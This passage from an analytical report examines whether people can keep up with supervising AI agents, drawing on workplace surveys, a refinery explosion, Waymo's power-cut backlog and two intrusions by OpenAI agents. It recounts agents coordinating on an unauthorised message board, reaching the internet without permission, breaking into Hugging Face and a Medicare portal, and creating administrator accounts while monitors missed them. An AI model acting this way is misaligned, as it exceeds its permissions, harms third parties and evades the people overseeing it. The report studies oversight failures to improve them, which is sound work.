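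Staff increasingly used Claude to manage other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Neely (2026) gives the period as six months in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*. According to Park, the figures come from an automatic classifier applied to a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries to identify work such as writing reusable instructions, planning or reviewing for other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them.

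The 22 per cent is a share of sessions, not working time, and it measures supervision poorly. If Ruth spent an afternoon answering a coding agent's requests, her session would probably count as coding, whereas asking an agent to build a dashboard showing which agents were waiting would count as meta-work. The increase is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but it mainly shows that people were building more tools for supervision. They may have spent much more than 22 per cent of their time supervising, or less.

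Agents spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person, which is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Neely objects that measuring by the clock counts someone going home for the night as a delay. Even during working hours, a long wait does not necessarily mean the supervisor is overloaded. If a person supervises only one agent, it might work for two minutes and then wait eight while they think about the result. That agent also waits 80 per cent of the time, but there is no queue. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

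The volume of output is stronger evidence of a shortage of attention. Hochstein lists how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it may not need reading, because automatic tests can check some of the code. But reading more carefully would not help an engineer find faults in the part they never read.

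Choosing what to read is harder when every request looks equally important. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally worried whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger.

According to Park, the study also compared code written by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It found no difference in how often developers later deleted or reversed the code. This favours the view that people approve so much because agents are usually right. However, developers reverse only the faults they find, and they may examine code less closely if they did not write it. Engineers were also making about five times as many commits, or saved sets of changes, as in December 2025. If faults per commit had stayed the same, there would be about five times as many faults to catch.

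All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the agents its staff use. Anthropic did not release the underlying data. The company had tripled in size within a year, so new employees and projects may account for some of the changes. Its employees also face what one called "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Few other workplaces would show the same pattern yet.

### The "AI brain fry" survey

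Usage records cannot show whether supervising agents leaves people exhausted. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies to try to find out, and the *Harvard Business Review* published their findings in March as *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. Most of the researchers work for the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

The survey's main question, as quoted in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), asked whether people had ever felt mentally tired because of "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of" AI tools, to a degree "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Among respondents who used AI, 14 per cent said yes, or at most about 208 people.

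That question is difficult to answer accurately because respondents had to decide whether AI caused their fatigue and whether they had used it too much. A single bad day at any time was enough for a yes. The question also covers both overseeing AI and merely using it. One finance director in the study described going back and forth with AI over ideas and data until they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, which sounds exhausting but does not require supervising any agents.

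According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, workers with high oversight demands reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. If people rated their effort from 1 to 5, for example, an average of 4.0 instead of 3.5 would be about 14 per cent more. The survey compared different people at one time, so oversight might not have caused these differences. People with the hardest jobs may have both more AI to oversee and more reasons to be tired.

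The pattern across jobs fits the oversight explanation less well. Brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26 per cent, and only 6 per cent of legal staff reported it. ITPro puts the figure for software engineering at 18 per cent, although software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Marketing staff may have been using several writing and image programs at once, which is tiring in a different way from overseeing agents. Some of the variation could also be chance, because so few affected people were spread over so many jobs.

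People with brain fry reported 39 per cent more major errors. This is consistent with overload causing mistakes, but making mistakes is also stressful, and people who feel exhausted may remember their errors better. Self-reports also omit errors that supervisors don't notice, which are the ones that matter most in supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants usually felt confident about code that still contained a defect, and they would be unlikely to report those defects in a survey. A supervisor who reads carefully might therefore report more errors than one who approves everything.

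A company could test whether brain fry predicts missed failures by planting a bad request in some sessions and asking supervisors afterward how tired they feel. If the tired supervisors missed no more of these requests than the others, brain fry would still be unpleasant and a reason to change the work, but it would be a poor predictor of missed failures.

BCG also advises companies on introducing AI, as The Decoder points out. A consultancy benefits from giving a management problem a memorable name and recommending solutions. The answers may still be accurate, but the result would be more credible if researchers with nothing to sell also found it. It is also unclear whether the fatigue fades as people get used to the tools.

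### Three tools or three agents?

Self-reported productivity in the survey was highest among people who used three AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that it fell sharply at four or more, while The Decoder puts the drop at more than four. The Decoder calls three tools "the limit" in a heading and compares this with the limits of multitasking with agents.

The peak at three tools does not show how many agents one person can supervise, because one tool can run many agents or none. Ruth's twelve coding agents could all run in one program, which would make her a user of one tool. A colleague who uses a chatbot, a translation program, an image generator and a meeting transcriber has four tools and may have no agents. Each extra tool adds another screen and another set of habits to learn, while an extra agent adds more requests and more work to check. The peak happens to match the three sessions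 that most of the developers interviewed for ParallelPilot usually ran, but those were sessions with coding agents.

Even for tools, the peak does not show that adding a fourth would make a particular person less productive. People may use more tools because the first three did not work well, or because their jobs involve many different tasks. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give similar people different numbers of tools and count the work they completed correctly.

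### Hours of "botsitting"

In *Botsitting*, the blogger rawveg describes the Work AI Index, a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The workplace software company Glean published it in June 2026 with researchers from several universities. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising its output, finding its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards.

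Rawveg concludes that this work uses up about six in every ten hours saved. That is correct if respondents gave the 11 hours before subtracting the extra work, which would leave a gain of 4.6 hours. If they had already subtracted it, the gain is the full 11 hours. Respondents may easily have read the question either way.

Glean also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI products. Its survey appeared three months after BCG's, but respondents answered in December 2025 and January 2026, before much of the growth in agent use that Anthropic recorded among its staff. The 6.4 hours cover work with any kind of AI system, including time spent rewording a question to a chatbot, so the figure could be far too low for someone who supervises agents all day.

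## Four investigated incidents

An inquiry, unlike a survey or usage records, starts from a known failure and works back to what the people in charge could see at the time. Investigators have done this for a refinery explosion, a stalled fleet of robotaxis and two intrusions by AI agents. The evidence that people were overloaded is good for the refinery and the robotaxis but much weaker for the intrusions.

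### The Milford Haven refinery

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several connected units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators kept one unit running and kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although their screens showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. One of those pipes broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1.23 p.m., about five hours after the storm. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

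An investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even at ten seconds per alarm, this was 46 minutes of work for two operators who had 22 minutes between them, so their overload is documented.

The operators' lack of understanding made the overload worse. According to HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control panel graphics did not give them the process overviews they needed. They could look up separate readings but had to work out for themselves how the readings fitted together. In Endsley's terms, they had plenty to perceive but little help with comprehension. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have revealed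 that liquid was building up, even while the valve indicator was wrong.

The alarm flood in the last 11 minutes cannot explain the hours before it. HSE also blamed poor maintenance of the instruments, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. If the operators had shut it down at eleven o'clock, they would probably never have faced the 275 alarms. Shutting down a refinery unit is expensive, and it may have seemed unnecessary while the plant looked likely to recover. Ruth and Tomasz put off calling their senior colleague for a similar reason.

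HSE recommended displays that give an overview, including a comparison of what flows in and out. It also recommended fewer alarms, with the safety-critical ones easy to tell from the rest, and training that covers when to shut a plant down. Industry standards for alarms followed.

The two operators were watching one plant, so their span in the usual sense was small, but the plant's units fed one another, and trouble in one soon spread to the next. The refinery therefore resembles agents working on shared code more closely than a row of operating rooms does.

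### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its remote staff do not normally drive the cars but respond to requests from them. A car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe, which works much like an approval gate.

A power cut began in San Francisco at about 1.09 p.m. on Saturday 20 December 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). It affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added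 to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

As the power cut went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo also suspended the service, which was equivalent to pausing all the agents with one instruction. But a car that waits at a junction for an answer blocks traffic, so Waymo also had to move its cars out of the way.

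*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), covers a later city hearing on the disruption. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its answers both to the cars and on the hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. The same surge therefore left cars stalled and made it harder for firefighters to reach the people who could move them. A hotline with its own staff, whom nobody could reassign to the backlog, would have avoided this.

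In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. The figures for San Francisco on the day of the power cut may have been quite different, and judging whether staffing was adequate would also require knowing the number of requests per car.

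A rough calculation suggests that timing mattered more than the total amount of work. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, answering them all would have taken about 117 hours of work. Seventy people could do that in under two hours if the requests arrived evenly and they had nothing else to do. But a power cut stops many cars almost at once, and the staff were also looking after cars in other cities.

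Waymo's account documents overload, but it does not establish how many of the stalled cars were waiting for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a bystander could not tell a car that had lost its connection from one in a queue. A backlog also reflects less badly on Waymo than a fault in its driving software would. But Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo could settle the matter by checking when each stalled car sent a request and received an answer.

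Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. After the power cut, it began updating all its cars with more information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut without extra staff, but it also means fewer human checks. It would help less in a flood or an earthquake, when the cars would send different requests but still send them all at once.

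### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software in a closed environment. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's own technical report, published that August, lists several occasions on which staff or monitoring tools noticed something.

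| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Responders found a serious compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
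| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders investigated and soon stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |

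An internal team had seen signs even earlier, around 26 May, when it observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without being allowed to.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found out about a week after it ended. On 20 July, responders took only hours to close more than 300 of the storage areas that the agents used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July and stopped all work with the main model on 25 July.

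OpenAI and Hugging Face learned almost by accident that they were investigating the same incident. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found some credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and Hugging Face answered that it had already done so.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's systems picked up separate signs of the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was under way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The investigators then had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken almost 150 hours, so they used AI models to help. The commercial models they tried first refused to analyse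 the attack because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out, so the investigators had to set up a different model.

Overload could plausibly have delayed OpenAI's response, but no published evidence establishes that it did. The agents sent about 70,000 messages, far more than a few people could follow. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, when many companies have fewer people at work. But OpenAI's account of its response gives no figures for how many staff were on duty or how many other alerts they had. According to that account, responders investigated each alert and even found the message board on 27 June.

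They did not understand its importance. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or grasp what the communication between agents meant. An internal team had seen a message board in May and responders had found one in June, but the people with the most authority over the response still did not have this information when the tests resumed on 7 July. This was a failure of escalation that could have happened even when little else was going on.

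The alerts may also have been misleading because, during a hacking test, the test seems to fully explain any hacking that a monitoring tool detects. The broken database misled Ruth in the same way.

The decision of 27 June does have one feature of a cascade. The agents kept working for another week, until their activity brought down the shared service and responders had to spend two days on repairs. However, stopping one test in June might not have prevented the break-in, because agents in other tests could have found the same opportunities.

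Another, better documented explanation for the delay is missing monitors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This supports the explanation, but the test was easy because OpenAI chose records it already knew were bad. OpenAI would also need to know how many harmless records the reviewer flags, since even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms for every million harmless records.

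Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw comes from OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside investigation by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and found that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But they studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fall outside that week, so the investigation provides no real check on OpenAI's account of how people responded to them.

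Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits. Several also noticed how heavily the investigators had relied on AI. The investigators used an estimated $400,000 worth of it to analyse about a week of activity, mainly with a model that had played a small part in the break-in. The model once described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. One commenter feared that whoever handles alerts for hundreds or thousands of agents will see only summaries of summaries, in which coordination between agents is hard to spot. This is a prediction about future supervisors rather than a finding about OpenAI's, but the staff who overlooked the message board's significance had far more direct evidence than a summary.

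OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. This should reveal more, but it will also produce more alerts for somebody to judge. OpenAI also plans a more centralised process for responding to incidents, which would address the failure to pass information on.

### The Medicare data portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending also broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records. The government learned of the break-in in September.

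Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have known |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
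| 10 September to 19 September | 9 days | The news moved from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review billions of earlier training and testing runs. Nobody had been trying to read those runs, so the first 54 days are better described as a lack of supervision than as overload, though no team of people could have read them all. The agent had also been running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

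The next month's delay was partly OpenAI's choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Doctors in crisis training learn to call for help before they are sure they need it, and the same advice would have applied here. An early warning could have let the government close the hole in August, even if the details had later proved wrong.

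OpenAI's staff may also have been busy in August, since they were still dealing with the Hugging Face incident and reviewing a very large number of records. But the company has not given workload as the reason, and a short preliminary email takes little time to write.

OpenAI eventually sent five paragraphs about a "security vulnerability" to an email address where members of the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, received the email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September and found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. The email had waited 35 and a half hours, so either the gap between checks was longer than a day or somebody overlooked it on Thursday. Staff began to test whether the weakness was real only after the weekend. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and notified Australia's signals intelligence agency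 that day.

The email probably did not look urgent, because it arrived in the same place as tips from amateurs and contained reassurance about patients' records. As with the refund agent's request at the online shop, the recipients had to read it closely to tell it apart from the rest. An established contact between OpenAI and the government's security staff would have made that unnecessary. OpenAI may also have had a chance to raise the matter in person. Bot Mutiny cites a report that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach. It is not clear whether Altman knew about it by then.

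Overload is unsupported as an explanation for this case, because none of the published dates depends on anyone having too many agents or messages to handle. An inbox that staff check once a day delays an urgent message by half a day on average, even if it receives only one message a week. The case is still useful for teams that supervise agents because it shows how much time can pass after somebody notices a problem. More than 40 per cent of the time between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it passed after OpenAI knew.

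OpenAI apologised and set out stronger safeguards in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. OpenAI described the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*), though the delays that followed it were familiar.

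### Hindsight and missing cases

When OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June, they did not know what would happen in July, but anyone reading about it now does. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. A timeline strengthens this bias by leaving out everything that led nowhere. The table of OpenAI's alerts lists three from monitoring tools in just over three weeks, and each looks like an obvious warning, but on-call staff may have seen dozens of other alerts in that time.

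Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge the quality of a decision. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. When they changed the harm from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

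OpenAI acknowledges the problem, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. To find out whether the 27 June decision was reasonable, OpenAI could mix that alert with twenty others from the same month that came to nothing, remove the dates, and ask experienced responders from elsewhere which tests they would stop. If most would have stopped the 27 June test and few of the others, the decision was a mistake by the standards of the time. If they could not tell the alerts apart, the fault was in what the alerts contained.

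Hindsight is less of a problem for simple counts. Two operators could not have dealt properly with 275 alarms in 11 minutes, whether or not the refinery had exploded. One such case is enough to show that an alarm system can produce alarms faster than operators can handle them. The power cut in San Francisco likewise shows that one event can fill a queue of requests and block the emergency line at the same time.

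A single case cannot show how often this happens, because nobody holds an inquiry into the refinery storms and Waymo power cuts that staff handle successfully. An inquiry into an explosion that followed a flood of alarms would read the same whether one such flood in ten ended in an explosion or one in 1,000, a hundredfold difference in risk. The four cases are also not four independent pieces of evidence, since the two intrusions happened at one company within a month of each other and both involved agents that it was not monitoring closely.

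Investigators also have trouble dividing blame among several causes. At Milford Haven, a working valve, a better display or an earlier shutdown might each have prevented the explosion, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to the alarms.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst incidents. Such records would include the less dramatic cases. To calculate a rate of failed supervision, a company would also have to record how many agents each person was supervising and how many requests were waiting, both when something went wrong and when nothing did.

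## Measurable signs that supervision is failing

Incident records can help explain a failure afterwards, but a team also needs figures it can use to spot one while there is still time to act. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each item, how often they escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own limits and report no test of whether these figures predict failures.

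### Why results look normal until late

A patient who is losing blood can have nearly normal blood pressure for some time, because the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow. When the body can no longer compensate, the pressure drops suddenly, which doctors call decompensation. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, apply the term to organisations, with examples from firefighting and crisis management. An organisation decompensates when it exhausts its capacity to adapt as problems cascade. Until then, results look normal because people make up for the growing disturbance, for instance by working faster or skipping breaks, but their reserve shrinks as they do so.

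Suppose requests at the online shop rise from 18 an hour to 72. At two minutes each, they would take 144 minutes an hour, but Ruth and Tomasz have only 120 between them. If they cut each review to 90 seconds, they need 108 minutes and can answer all 72. A manager who counts answers would see four times the usual output, even though each request would get less care and the engineers would have almost no time to spare.

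Faults in the agents' own work also tend to show late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model made these judgements, and the study included no successful runs, which may contain similar warnings. But a team that waits for bad results will probably learn of a fault long after someone could have caught it.

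Woods therefore recommends monitoring how much capacity people have left to respond, and adapting before it runs out. His 2025 lecture slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, apply this advice to AI agents but give no numerical threshold at which a team of supervisors should act.

### Eight signs, in their likely order

If overload is the cause, load should rise first and waits should follow. People then save time by checking less, lose track of the agents and call for help late. This order is an inference from queueing and decompensation, and no study seems to have followed a team through the whole sequence. A shared failure can produce several signs within minutes, and a supervisor who has lost skill may miss faults even when not busy.

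Utilisation, the share of time that supervisors are busy, should rise first. A team can calculate it from the times at which supervisors open and answer requests, preferably in intervals of ten or fifteen minutes, because a daily average hides bursts. Drone and missile operators performed worse when their utilisation was above about 70 per cent. The figure can be too low if the log omits time spent repairing faulty work or watching a dashboard, and it drops further when supervisors skim requests.

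Another measure is the age of the oldest unanswered request, which reveals a single neglected agent that an average wait would hide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes timing the whole delay in three parts: from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A surge of flags mainly lengthens the wait for review, and faster detection would not shorten that wait. The age of the oldest request misses problems that nobody has noticed, because they have no request, and such problems caused the longest waits among drone operators. Supervisors can also lower the age by approving requests without reading them.

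Supervisors' response times may grow through a shift, as they did for nurses, by about 15 per cent an hour. To measure this, a team would need to compare similar requests from early and late in the shift, when similar numbers were waiting. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a busy afternoon for tiredness. Hourly comparisons may be too coarse, because CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, mentions a study in which baggage screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Tired supervisors may not slow down at all if they start approving everything, which is quick.

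The time spent on each review is therefore also useful to track, particularly if it falls as volume rises. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent much longer on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect, while their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved it. Time was more useful than the eye, heart and breathing measurements taken with smart glasses and a watch, none of which reliably indicated who would resolve a defect.

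Review time means little without the size of the item reviewed. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, so someone who approves a 400-line change after one minute cannot have read it all. But a familiar request may need only a few seconds, and a long review may mean that the supervisor stepped away with the window open.

Careless supervisors and reliable agents can both produce an approval rate near 100 per cent, as the usage records showed. A sudden change is more informative. If approvals rise from 90 to 100 per cent within an hour, the agents probably haven't improved that fast, although they may be sending easier requests. Supervisors who know that a manager watches the rate can also try to look careful by refusing a few harmless requests.

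Silenced alerts are easy to count, but teams silence some of them for good reason, as the San Francisco hospital did with its alarm for extra heartbeats. A better measure is therefore the number of alerts that somebody has switched off without recording a reason or a time to switch them back on. Nobody seems to have tested whether supervisors who silence more alerts miss more failures.

A more serious sign is that supervisors cannot say what an agent is doing. To test this, a colleague can pick an agent at random and ask its supervisor what the agent is working on, why, and what it will do next. These questions roughly cover Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A wrong answer matters less if the agent's next hour of work is harmless.

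Late calls for help should come last among these signs. The team can measure the minutes from an agreed trigger, such as a request that has waited ten minutes, to the call. It should also count the times when nobody called, because otherwise supervisors who never ask for help would have no late calls on record. Woods summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents that found "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control" when crews had difficulty managing their automation. This suggests that late handovers contribute to failures, but the re-analysis did not include flights on which a late handover did no harm.

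### Asking supervisors what they know

A freeze test is a more formal check of situation awareness than a colleague's question. Researchers stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask, for example, which aircraft will need attention next. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The test depends on memory, so someone who knows exactly where to look things up may score badly. A team can often pause its coding agents for two minutes, so it can run this test during real work, which isn't possible with aircraft in flight.

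Researchers can also leave the displays on, ask a question during the work and time the answer. A slow answer suggests the person had to search for the information, and a delay in accepting the question suggests they were busy. But the question adds work, and it may draw attention to a problem that the person would otherwise have missed.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) used questions of this kind in a study of people overseeing agents that operate graphical programs. Participants left six questions unanswered with an ordinary chat display and three with a new one. With the chat display, they often kept chatting without inspecting what the agent had done. Unanswered questions could be an easily measured sign of divided attention, but nine are too few to establish a difference between the displays.

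The same study used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The average workload was 39 with the chat display and 30 with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Only physical demand differed significantly, which is surprising because the work was done at a screen.

Workload scores can also give false reassurance. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation often lowers workload but also reduces situation awareness and worsens recovery when the automation fails. A supervisor may feel comfortable because they have stopped following the work. Asking people to rate their own awareness does not fully solve this. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) notes that the attention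 parts of such ratings overlap with workload, while comprehension is separate.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better than asking how confident they feel. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved one hidden defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the task where they resolved the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

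Expert observers can rate awareness without interrupting anyone. *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid* (2025) lists scales they use for this in surgery, anaesthesia and intensive care. Observers have much less to see when a supervisor works at a screen. On tasks where they resolved the defect, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. An observer could easily mistake that careful reading for idleness.

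### Planted threats in airport baggage

Planted test items directly measure whether a supervisor would catch a fault, which none of the methods above does. Airports have used them for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the picture was planted. The system records every hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

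The planted images also make threats less rare, which should help screeners stay alert. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people who watched simulated surveillance cameras for two hours missed about 45 per cent of threats when there were only two threats. The researcher suggested that guards could improve with repetition.

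In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport, to find out how many images a fair score requires. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation between scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. In the earlier years, reaching that level took about 100 images per screener. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable for decisions about individuals, took at least 357.

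As the average score rose, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. By the last six months, measuring a screener's performance with a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the stored pictures.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost one and a half times the odds of finding an item, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. This is good evidence that scores on planted images reflect the ability to find real items. However, screeners did better on the planted images than in the covert tests, so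 a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would catch 90 per cent of real threats.

One reason may be that some planted images look fake, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found that poor alignment made threats easier to spot. About one image in six was poorly aligned, and they estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7. Buser and colleagues, citing the same group's earlier work, put the share of unrealistic images at one in three. Even at that share, the effect on the miss rate would be only about two percentage points.

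The airport's system also did not measure false alarms properly, because screeners often have other good reasons to stop a bag, such as a large bottle of liquid. A screener who stopped every bag would therefore get a perfect score. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was planted in it.

### Planted faults for people who oversee AI

Some recent tests plant errors in AI systems' work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings that three AI agents had jointly given to teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors and 55 per cent of the largest, so a team could make its supervisors look better or worse by planting larger or smaller errors.

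*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and that nobody has run or publicly shared a comparable test of the AI companies' reviewers. It proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and counting those that neither the automatic monitors nor the reviewers catch. If the monitors forward half of the flaws to reviewers, who catch 90 per cent of those, the company catches 45 per cent overall. Planting the flaws directly in the reviewers' queue would give a misleading 90 per cent.

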